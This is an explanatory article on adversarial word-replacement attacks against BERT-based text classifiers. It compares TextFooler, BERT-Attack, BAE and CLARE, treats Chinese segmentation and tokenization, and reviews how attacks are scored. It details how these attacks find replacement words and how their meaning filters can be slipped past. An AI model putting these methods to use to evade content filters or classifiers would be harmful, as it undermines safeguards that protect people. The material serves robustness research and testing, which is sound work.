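# Masked language models as a source of replacement words in adversarial text attacks, with a focus on Chinese

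## What is a word-replacement attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews, sport or business for news stories, and types of offence for court records. A word-replacement attack changes a few words of a text so that the classifier gives the wrong label, although a human reader would still give the right one. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is the target model. People can use these attacks to evade filters, but researchers mostly use them to test how much a classifier's labels depend on wording that shouldn't matter, and sometimes to train a more robust classifier.

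*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the rating to negative, with 100% confidence.

In symbols, let F be the classifier, x a text that it labels correctly and x′ the altered version. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set two conditions:

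F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the two texts are, and ε is the minimum the attacker chooses. Some attacks also cap the share of words that may change. The similarity score is a substitute for a human reader's judgment, and sometimes a poor one.

An attacker can change an image without anyone noticing by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see. Any two different texts can be told apart, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out, so a definition of an attack on text has to list what must stay the same. The paper lists meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs clean grammar, whereas someone who passes round an illegal PDF does not care if readers notice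 odd wording. Even a perfect synonym can be ruled out if it changes the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" does when the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

### The attack loop

In the usual setting the attacker cannot look inside the target model. They can send it texts and read off the probability it gives each label, and that is all. This is a black-box attack. (In a white-box attack they also have the model's parameters and can compute from them which words push the output most. In the hard-label setting they have less than usual, only the winning label.)

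Probabilities are enough to find out which words matter, because the attacker can hide the words one at a time and watch the output. Write S for the text, y for its correct label and o_y(S) for the target model's score for that label. The importance of a word w is

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S without w)

A large positive value means the prediction relied on w, while a negative value means w counted against it. Two common ways to remove the word are to delete it, as Jin and colleagues do, or to replace it with a neutral mask symbol, as *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) does. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the old label's score, which ranks such words higher.

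The attacker then ranks the words by importance, replaces the top one with each candidate from a list, and sends each altered text to the target model. If a candidate changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words or reaches a limit on the number of changes. The generator is the word list or model that supplies the candidates, and K is the number of top-ranked candidates it keeps for each position.

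In an invented example, the review is "A charming film with a thin plot", the correct label is positive, and the target model gives "positive" a probability of 0.92. The attacker leaves function words such as "a" and "with" alone and hides the other four words one at a time.

| Hidden word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |
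| thin | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The attacker starts with "charming". Suppose the generator offers "delightful", "pleasant" and "quaint", and the probability of "positive" becomes 0.90, 0.71 and 0.58. None of these flips the label, so the attacker keeps "quaint", which lowers the probability most, and turns to "film". "Movie" lowers the probability to 0.55. "Picture" lowers it to 0.46, which flips the label to negative and ends the attack. The attack has changed two of the seven words and used ten queries: one for the original text, four for the importance scores and five for the candidates. A reader might no longer call "A quaint picture with a thin plot" a positive review, because "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming", and the basic loop doesn't check for such changes in meaning.

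The loop is a shortcut, because a 20-word text with 50 candidates per word has 51²⁰ possible versions (around 10³⁴), too many to test. Going word by word takes at most 1 + 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,021 queries, but the attacker can miss a combination of words that would have worked, since each choice is final and the ranking comes from the unaltered text. Genetic algorithms, which recombine many altered versions at once, search more widely but need more queries. In the comparison that Li and colleagues published with BERT-Attack, one such algorithm needed 6,493 queries per IMDB film review, against 1,134 for a word-by-word attack.

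### TextFooler and fixed word embeddings

That word-by-word attack was TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its generator is a set of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or a point in a space where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Words with different meanings can also occur in similar contexts. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that "fast" lies near "slow" and "east" near "west". TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which have been further processed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

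For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.7 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). It drops those with a different part of speech. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns the original and altered sentences into one vector each, and TextFooler rejects the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart. If several of the remaining candidates change the classifier's label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity.

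Jin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 test texts per dataset, with 2019 BERT classifiers among the targets. On short film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. Much of the drop comes from the ranking step. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. The similarity filter weakens the attack only slightly. Without it, accuracy on the short reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the average similarity score dropped from 0.65 to 0.58.

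TextFooler does not consider context when it lists candidate replacements. Each word has a single point in the embedding space, so its neighbours are the same in every sentence and may belong to the wrong sense of the word. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" can replace "show" when evidence shows that something is true, but not when a person shows someone an object. The replacement still passed the part-of-speech check and the sentence filter. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE draw their candidates from a masked language model, on the idea that a generator that takes the surrounding words into account should do better.

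### Tokens and masked prediction

A masked language model learns by filling gaps in text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 3.3 billion words of English from books and Wikipedia. They chose 15% of the positions at random and trained the network to restore the original tokens there from the words on both sides. They put a mask symbol at 80% of the chosen positions and a random token at 10%, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not mask every chosen position because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model, so training only on masks would create a mismatch.

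For each chosen position, the network outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Given "The … barked all night", a trained model should give "dog" most of the probability and perhaps give smaller shares to "dogs", "hound" and "puppy". An attacker wants these less likely words as possible replacements for "dog", although training scores the model only on the probability it gives the correct word.

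Devlin and colleagues turn BERT into a classifier by adding one output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. This step, called fine-tuning, took them at most an hour on a single specialised processor. Fine-tuned BERT models became the usual targets for word-replacement attacks, so the model that generates the replacement words and the model under attack may well have started as the same network.

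The vocabulary entries are tokens, which need not be whole words. The English BERT has about 30,000 of them. Common words have a token each, while rarer ones are split into several. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (2022) gives the example of "undeniably", which BERT splits into "un", "deni" and "ably". Byte pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language, is one standard way to produce such subwords. It starts from single characters, counts every neighbouring pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol and repeats. After enough merges, frequent words have become single symbols, while rare words are still in parts.

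This causes attackers only limited trouble in English, because most words that matter to a film review have their own token. The merging also stops at word boundaries, which English marks with spaces.

### Characters and words in Chinese

Chinese is written without spaces between words. Its basic written unit is the character (字, *zì*), which stands for one syllable and normally one unit of meaning. A word (词, *cí*) may be one character or several, as in 生活 ("life").

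The share of Chinese words longer than one character depends on whether one counts distinct words or running text. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *LexCHI*, found that of 99,121 distinct words from film and television subtitles, only 5.4% had one character, 46.2% had two and 24.7% had three. Short words make up more of running text because they are repeated often. Among the 10,117 words of reading material in the *Hong Kong Corpus of Chinese Sentence and Passage Reading*, 46.3% had one character and 50.4% had two. About seven in ten characters in that material are therefore part of a longer word, so an attack that swaps one character at a time will usually alter part of a word.

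Dividing the unspaced string into words is called segmentation, and it is difficult because the same characters can often be grouped in different ways. *Exploring Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Features for Chinese Textual Entailment* (2015) gives the example 研究生命還有多少年. The string means "how many more years can one do research" if it is cut after the fourth character. If it is cut after the third, so that 研究生 ("graduate student") forms a word, it becomes a question about how many more years the graduate student can survive. Overlaps of this kind are common. The correct division of 部分居民生活水平 ("the living standard of some residents") is 部分/居民/生活/水平, but *Word Segmentation for Asian Languages* (2024) points out that 分居 ("separation") and 民生 ("people's livelihood"), which cross these boundaries, are also words. New names and technical terms cause further errors, since a segmentation program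 may have no record of them.

There is no single agreed way to divide Chinese text into words. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows how two standard datasets divide a sentence about the basketball player Yao Ming reaching the final. One keeps his name as a single word and the other splits it into surname and given name; they also divide "final" differently. Chinese readers also disagree about word boundaries. *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* (Oralova and Kuperman, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which readers marked the boundaries in plain text and agreed with one another 64% of the time on average.

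Many developers of language models have avoided having to divide Chinese text into words by working with characters instead. Meng and colleagues make a good case for this. They ran Jieba, the most widely used open-source segmentation program, on a standard collection of Chinese text and got 50,266 distinct words, of which 48.7% appeared only once, too rarely for a network to learn much about them. In their tests on translation, sentence matching, next-word prediction and classification, character models beat word models on nearly every dataset. The common Chinese BERT also reads and predicts one character at a time.

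Working with single characters may be a sound choice for understanding text, but it is poorly suited to generating replacement words. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* that swapping single characters cannot keep a text fluent or preserve its meaning. For example, replacing the second character of 生活 ("life") with 气 produces 生气 ("to be angry").

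### How researchers score an attack

The simplest measure is attacked accuracy, the share of test texts that the target model still labels correctly once the attack has done its work. Lower means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. Suppose a model labels 90 texts of 100 correctly, and 30 after the attack. The attack has changed 60 of the 90, so

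success rate = (90 − 30) / 90 ≈ 67%

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) defines the rate in this way. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all 100 texts instead, which would give the same attack a score of 60%. The success rate also depends on the classifier's starting accuracy. One of the attacks that Li and colleagues ran on Chinese text lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 60.0% to 11.0% on a task with 119 categories, and from 93.0% to 12.0% on court records. The accuracies after the attack are nearly equal, but the success rates are 82% and 87%, because the model had already misclassified about 40% of the texts in the first task before the attack.

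Perturbation rate is the share of a text that the attack alters, and it depends on whether the text is measured in characters or words. If a Chinese sentence has 20 characters in 12 words, replacing one two-character word changes 10% of the characters but about 8% of the words. The number of queries measures how much work the attack takes, and it grows with the length of the text. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for film reviews of about 20 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

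For fluency the usual automatic measure is perplexity, which comes from a language model that reads left to right. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. *LBA* (2026) computes perplexity with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and also counts the grammatical errors an attack adds. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports the change in perplexity from the original text, which is fairer when some originals are already clumsy. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed, so replacing "charming" with "boring" in the review above would probably barely affect it.

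Embedding similarity is meant to measure how well the altered text keeps the original meaning. It is the same cosine between sentence vectors that TextFooler uses as a filter, but here it is reported as a result. When Jin and colleagues compared average similarity with average perturbation rate on their classification tasks, perturbation rate accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity. They took this as support for both measures, but it could equally mean that the similarity score adds little to a count of the changed words. The score can also miss properties that matter in specialised text. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, warns that a high score does not guarantee that the altered request is still valid or still malicious.

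These measures are still used when the target is a large language model. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports success rate, perturbation rate and similarity for attacks on models from the Qwen and Gemma families, though it has to leave out the texts that those models refuse to answer.

Human ratings are the real test, and they depend heavily on the question. Jin and colleagues' judges gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. They also rated each altered text as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, for an average of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues thought asking about similarity was too lenient, since two sentences that differ by one word look similar whatever that word is. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 for "agree".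 The two studies did not use all the same texts and target models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so *LBA* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for part of the judging. GPT-4o checks whether the altered text still fits its original label, and it is cheap enough to run on every example. But a language model may be misled by the same substitutions as the classifier under attack, and it would then count a good adversarial example as a bad one.

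## How does a masked language model propose replacements?

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, built by three groups of researchers in 2020, take their candidate replacements from a masked language model. All three attacks still try candidates on the target model and keep the ones that harm its predictions most. They differ in whether the masked language model is given the word it is replacing, and in how they discard candidates that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

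### BERT-Attack

BERT outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at every position of a text, whether or not that position is masked. In BERT-Attack, Li, Ma and colleagues therefore run BERT once on the original, unmasked sentence and save the K most probable entries at each position. For a text of n tokens, this produces a table of n rows and K columns, which supplies the candidates for the whole attack.

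The attacker then works through the words in order of importance. If a word is a single token, its row in the table is its candidate list. BERT-Attack removes function words such as "the" and "of" from the list, along with antonyms in sentiment tasks, and tries the rest on the target model. For the invented review "A charming film with a thin plot", one run of BERT would supply the candidates for "charming", "film", "thin" and "plot".

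The single run takes little compute, but BERT-Attack never updates the table afterward. If it has already replaced "charming" with "quaint", its candidates for "film" still come from the sentence containing "charming". This hardly matters after one or two changes, but after ten, a candidate may suit the original sentence better than the edited one.

A larger K gives the attacker more chances, and Li, Ma and colleagues found that the success rate rises with it. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists K = 48 for BERT-Attack, while the version in OpenAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, defaults to 36. Li, Ma and colleagues also tried dropping candidates with low prediction scores. On IMDB film reviews, this saved only 14 of 454 queries per text and made the attack slightly weaker.

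### BAE

In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) wanted to avoid replacements that ignore the context. For example, "broke" can mean "poor", but it doesn't fit in "The restaurant service was poor", where "terrible" would.

In replace mode, BAE masks the most important word and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillings. It discards function words, antonyms (in sentiment tasks only) and anything with a different part of speech from the original word. It also discards a filling if the similarity between the altered and original texts falls below 0.8, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses.

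BAE tests the remaining candidates on the target model and chooses among them as TextFooler does. If the label has not changed, BAE masks the next word in the modified text. Later predictions therefore depend on earlier changes, unlike those of BERT-Attack.

In insert mode, BAE keeps an important word and places the mask symbol to its left or right. The part-of-speech filter does not apply because there is no original word to compare with. Two other modes combine replacement and insertion. One either replaces a word or inserts a token beside it, and the other replaces the word and then inserts a token beside the replacement.

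Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "This film offers many delights and surprises". Replace mode changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and insert mode changed it to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Both versions made a BERT sentiment classifier switch from positive to negative, even though the second adds the positive words "lovely" and "pleasant". Insertion gives the attacker a lot of freedom because an added word has to fit the gap but does not have to match the meaning of any existing word.

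### CLARE

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which adds a third operation to replacing and inserting tokens. It can merge two neighbouring tokens by covering both with a single mask symbol. The filling may be one of the two tokens, which amounts to deleting the other, as when "New York" becomes "York", or it may be something new. Li, Zhang and colleagues allow merging only in noun phrases because this gave them more grammatical text.

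One example is a news report about the US government's "cybersecurity chief". The model's candidates for replacing "cybersecurity" include "security", "surveillance" and "encryption". It proposes "technology" or "defense" as a word to insert between the two, and "chief" or "consultant" as a single word to replace both. TextFooler could not attack "cybersecurity" because its fixed embeddings have no entry for the word.

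CLARE does not keep a fixed number of candidates. Let x be the original text, x̃ the text with a mask symbol in it, x̃_z the same text with the mask filled by token z, and V the generator's vocabulary. The candidate set is

Z = { z ∈ V : p_MLM(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }

where p_MLM is the probability from the masked language model and sim is the sentence similarity. The lower-case k is a minimum probability and has nothing to do with the number K. From this set CLARE picks the token that leaves the target model F with the lowest probability for the correct label y:

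z* = arg min over z in Z of p_F(y | x̃_z)

Chiang and Lee give the settings as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Since probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 tokens can exceed 0.005 at one position, and on average 42 do. The list is shorter where few words fit the context. After "the United States of", for example, perhaps only "America" would exceed the threshold, whereas a fixed K of 50 would add 49 far less probable words.

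CLARE also ranks positions differently. BERT-Attack and BAE first measure how much the prediction depends on each word and then look for a replacement, but an important word may have no usable substitute. CLARE finds the best filling for each operation at each position, up to 3n operations for a text of n tokens, and ranks the operations by how much they damage the prediction. It keeps only the best operation at each position, so it cannot merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace "Seattle" with "Boston". It then applies the operations, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

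This thorough search requires many queries. A 20-token text has up to 60 operations with 42 candidates each, which makes about 2,500 queries to the target model before the similarity filter and the noun-phrase rule reduce the number. The word-by-word loop needs at most 1,021 for the same text.

CLARE's generator is a compressed version of RoBERTa, a 2019 masked language model closely related to BERT. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that BERT is poorly suited to attacking a classifier built on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan similarly explain why TextFooler sometimes beats BAE's replace mode: a classifier that started as the same network as BERT may treat words that BERT predicts in the same place as similar. The evidence for this is thin, since CLARE's success rate on news texts was 79.1% with the compressed RoBERTa and 78.4% with BERT.

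| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible to the generator? | Yes | No, when replacing | No, when replacing |
| Edits | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |
| Candidates per position | Top K | Top 50 | All above a probability of 0.005 |
| Minimum sentence similarity | Varies by dataset, at most 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Generator runs for n single-token words | 1 | Up to n when only replacing | Up to 3n |

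### Masking the word or leaving it visible

Li, Ma and colleagues leave the word to be replaced visible instead of masking it, and they use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why. If the attacker masks "cat", the remaining words give no clue that the sentence was about a cat, and "I like the dog" is just as fluent. If the word stays visible, the model has it as input when proposing replacements. This also takes less computation, because masking requires a new run of the model for every position.

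BERT can suggest alternatives to a word it can see, probably because of how it was trained. Some of the tokens it had to predict were left unchanged and others were replaced with random ones, so it had to learn when a visible token was likely to be correct. A random token rarely fits its context, so one that does fit is almost certainly the original, and BERT gives it most of the probability. An attack on the unmasked sentence therefore has to choose its candidates from the tokens that share the remaining probability.

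In *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022) compared ways of getting substitutes from language models. They noticed that when the word to be replaced is left visible, a masked language model often gives it nearly all the probability, which makes the ranking of the other words less reliable. Leaving the word visible still worked clearly better than masking it.

*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT's suggestions when the original word is visible and when it is masked. For each substitute in the benchmark, up to ten people said whether they would use it if they had written the sentence, and it counted as acceptable if more than half said yes. BERT's top ten suggestions were then scored from 0 to 100, combining precision (how many suggestions are acceptable) with recall (how many acceptable substitutes appear). BERT scored 15.7 with the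 word visible and 10.7 with it masked.

When Lee and colleagues counted only the suggestions their judges had rated, the scores were almost equal, at 31.7 and 30.9. The masked model seems to suggest nearly as many good substitutes, but with more unrelated words mixed in. These unrelated words matter less to an attacker who tries 50 candidates than to a writer who wants the best ten, if the attacker's filters can remove them.

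The gap also depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about the masked word. One of the benchmark's sentences describes an "e-commerce free zone" in Dubai near another "free zone". When the first "zone" is masked, the model can still copy the second. After reranking, the masked and unmasked versions shared eight of their top ten suggestions.

Seeing the word does not guarantee a substitute with the same meaning. Arefyev and colleagues gave several models a sentence about bad weather in which "there was no phone". XLNet, another language model from 2019, ranked "electricity" and "internet" above "telephone", the substitute that all the human annotators had chosen, even though it had access to the original word. The researchers corrected this by multiplying two probabilities:

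P(s | C, T) ∝ P(s | C) × P(s | T)

Here s is the substitute, C the context and T the original word. The first factor comes from the language model, and the second increases as the embeddings of s and T get closer. Adding the second factor moved "telephone" ahead of "electricity" and "internet". But it worsened the results for "can" in "garbage can", replacing the model's earlier suggestions of "bin" and "container" with "could" and "will". A fixed embedding of "can" mostly reflects its use as a verb, so the correction brought back TextFooler's problem with word senses.

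Other researchers have partly hidden the original word or shown it to the model elsewhere in the input. Li, Ma and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Zhou and colleagues in support of leaving the word visible, but that method partly obscures the word by randomly setting some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. According to *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022), this helped on an older benchmark but not on the one by Lee and colleagues. *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution* (2021) instead gives BERT the sentence twice, once intact and once with the word masked, and reads the prediction at the mask. BERT can then use the original word without having it at the position it must predict. This still takes one run per word, on an input twice as long.

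Later papers sometimes confuse BERT-Attack and BAE. According to the original papers, BAE masks the word and BERT-Attack leaves it visible. Chiang and Lee describe them the other way round, and the CLARE paper also calls BERT-Attack a masking method.

### Words that BERT splits into several tokens

When BERT splits a word into several tokens, BERT-Attack's table has a row for each token. "Undeniably" has three rows, for "un", "deni" and "ably", and each row holds K candidates for its token. BERT-Attack forms every combination of one candidate per row, which makes K^t combinations for a word of t tokens. It joins each combination into a string, uses BERT to compute its perplexity and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity.

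With K = 12, a two-token word has 12² = 144 combinations and a three-token word has 12³ = 1,728, of which the attack keeps 12. With K = 48, there are 2,304 and 110,592 combinations. BERT has to process each combination for a split word as a separate input, although it can handle many in one batch. Li, Ma and colleagues' description of their method as needing only one run of the masked language model is therefore true only for words that have their own token.

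In tests, including split words made the attack modestly more effective, lowering the target model's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews from 7.1% to 5.1%. On the longer IMDB reviews, including them raised the average running time from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds per text.

OpenAttack limits the number of combinations by taking only the top four candidates for each fragment and scoring only the first 24 combinations. A two-token word has 16 combinations, so OpenAttack scores them all. A three-token word has 64, and the program lists them in order, starting with those that use the top candidate for the first fragment. The first 24 therefore include only the top two candidates for that fragment. For a four-token word, the first 24 all use BERT's top prediction for the first fragment, which will usually be the original fragment because the word was visible to BERT.

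OpenAttack also scores each combination without the surrounding sentence. For a combination c with tokens c₁ to c_t, the score is

PPL(c) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(cᵢ | c) )

This differs from ordinary perplexity because BERT's input contains the whole combination, including the token it is scoring. A low value suggests that the fragments fit together, but not that the resulting word suits the sentence. The context influences the choice of each fragment but not the choice among combinations, and the procedure doesn't check whether the result is a real word.

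BAE and CLARE avoid this explosion by filling each mask with one token, but this limits them to words that have a token of their own. Arefyev and colleagues point out that BERT's vocabulary covers only a fraction of the possible substitutes.

Split words are a side issue in English, but with the usual character-based BERT for Chinese they are the normal case.

### Why "good" leads to "bad"

The main weakness of all these generators is that they can propose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with "the food was good". If the attacker masks "good", BERT may well propose "bad", because people write both sentences about restaurants. BERT is trained to predict which words are likely in a gap, and nothing in that training requires those words to mean the same thing. Leaving "good" visible gives the model more information about the topic and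 the kind of word, but "bad" matches "good" in both, so BERT may still propose it.

The attack loop makes this worse because it searches for the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and in a positive review few words lower it more than "bad". The result looks like a successful attack, but the review is now negative and the classifier labels it correctly. In a task that sorts news by topic, the same swap would change the meaning without changing the correct label. This may be why BERT-Attack and BAE filter out antonyms only in sentiment tasks.

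Chiang and Lee counted how often such candidates appear. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked, generated 30 candidates for each word it had changed, and sorted them with WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms and antonyms for each sense of a word. The averages per list of 30 were:

| Source of candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
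|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Leaving the word visible increases the number of both synonyms and antonyms. There was only about one antonym for every 11 to 17 lists, but these were news texts, full of names and nouns that have no antonym. Lists for the adjectives that make a film review positive or negative would probably contain more.

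The last column needs some caution. Chiang and Lee regard nearly everything in it as unsuitable, but they did not ask human judges, and WordNet is a strict standard. Arefyev and colleagues found that a substantial share of the substitutes people propose have no direct WordNet relation to the original word. Still, most candidates in a list of 30 are bound to be poor whatever the generator. Lee and colleagues' judges saw about 60 substitutes per word and accepted four on average. An attack that keeps 30 or 50 candidates therefore relies heavily on its filters.

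### What the filters miss

The stop-word filter removes function words from the candidates, which prevents some broken sentences, but it does not remove "bad" or any other content word. BAE's part-of-speech filter does not help much either, because "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. It preserves grammar more than meaning, and BERT-Attack omits it on the assumption that words predicted from context will usually be grammatical.

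The antonym filter is more useful. BERT-Attack and BAE both use the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses to find synonyms, in which antonyms lie far apart. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity in these embeddings separates correct synonyms from other candidates. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the threshold scored 0.98 for antonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 for other forms of the same word. The last score is worse than chance because "recommends", for example, lies closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does.

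Even a perfect antonym list would miss some replacements that change a sentence's meaning. "The food was cold" and "the food was late" are both complaints, though neither adjective is the opposite of "good". A replacement can also weaken the sentiment without reversing it. In one of BAE's examples, "Our server was great" becomes "Our server was decent", which is much fainter praise.

Some versions of these attacks do not use the antonym filter, and OpenAttack's BERT-Attack leaves it off by default. When a user turns it on, the program keeps only the BERT candidates that are also among the original word's neighbours in the fixed embeddings. This removes the antonym "bad", but it also removes any good suggestions that are not among those neighbours, and BERT was used to find such suggestions. If the original word is missing from the embeddings, the program keeps all of BERT's candidates.

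Sentence similarity should catch what the other filters miss, since it compares whole texts. Chiang and Lee tested it by replacing one to ten words in news texts with one kind of substitute at a time and measuring the similarity to the original in a 15-word window. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and even with random common words the average stayed above roughly 0.80. CLARE's threshold of 0.7 would let most of these texts through, and BAE's 0.8 would stop only some. BERT-Attack compares the whole text rather than a window, which raises the scores further because more of the words are unchanged.

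This happens because the two texts share most of their words. Chiang and Lee note that developers rarely train sentence encoders to tell such near-identical sentences apart. This especially helps insertions, which keep every original word. In one of CLARE's examples, a character tries a spell and "nothing happened". The attack changes this to "nothing unexpected happened", which leaves open whether the spell worked.

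A test by Li, Zhang and colleagues shows that the similarity filter does little by itself. They removed CLARE's probability threshold and drew 200 random tokens from the vocabulary as candidates for each position, leaving only the similarity filter to screen them. The attack succeeded on 95.7% of news texts, up from 79.1%, and the average perplexity of the altered texts nearly doubled. When they removed the similarity filter and kept the probability threshold, the success rate rose only to 82.4%. The masked language model's probabilities thus do much of the filtering, but they favor any word that fits the context, including "bad".

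An attack can weaken the filter further by comparing each new version of the text with the previous one instead of with the original, as in the settings that Chiang and Lee list for BAE. Each change can then be small enough to pass, even as the changes add up to a large difference from the original.

An obvious remedy is to raise the similarity thresholds. Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler, using the levels at which people agreed that the meaning had survived. These were 0.98 between sentences and 0.9 between the swapped words, far above the usual settings. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. The word-level threshold mattered most. Without it, the rate on the short reviews rose to 52.9%. They did not test a masked language model, for which the word-level threshold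 would probably leave only words that a fixed embedding already places close to the original.

Strict thresholds also favour changes of word form, because no other kind of substitute scores as high. Chiang and Lee noticed that many examples that pass Morris and colleagues' filters simply put a verb in the wrong form. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have caught these errors. To test it, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 error-free news texts and corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs in each. LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per text.

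A filter that compares the claims in the two sentences might work better. *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution* pairs the original sentence with each altered version and ranks the candidates with a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Such a model should reject "the food was bad" as a version of "the food was good", because they contradict each other. The model has to run once for every candidate, so the method loses much of the speed that BERT-Attack gained by processing the sentence only once.

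## Are its suggestions better than synonyms, and do they keep the meaning?

In English tests, attacks that use a masked language model usually produce more fluent text than synonym attacks and often change fewer words, but they also change the meaning more often. Whether they succeed more often depends largely on how strictly the researchers filter the candidates. Most of the models attacked are fine-tuned BERT classifiers, even in a comparison from 2026.

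### Success against BERT and older classifiers

In 2020 Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack and TextFooler as attacks on fine-tuned BERT, mostly using 1,000 test texts per task. AG News is a collection of short news items in four categories. Each pair of figures gives BERT-Attack first and TextFooler second.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before attack | Attacked accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
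|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 |

BERT-Attack and TextFooler lower accuracy by nearly the same amount, but in a Yelp review of average length BERT-Attack changes about six words and TextFooler changes about 20. BERT-Attack's small lead on Yelp depends on attacking words that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces. When it skips those words, it lowers accuracy only to 7.1%, while TextFooler lowers it to 6.6%.

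A generator that relies on context may do worse on short texts. Li, Ma and colleagues also attacked models for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In one dataset, the hypotheses average eight words, and attacking them with TextFooler lowered accuracy to 4.0%, while BERT-Attack lowered it only to 7.4%. On the premises, which average 18 words, BERT-Attack did better, lowering accuracy to 16.1% compared with TextFooler's 20.8%. The researchers suggest combining BERT-Attack with synonym replacement for very short texts.

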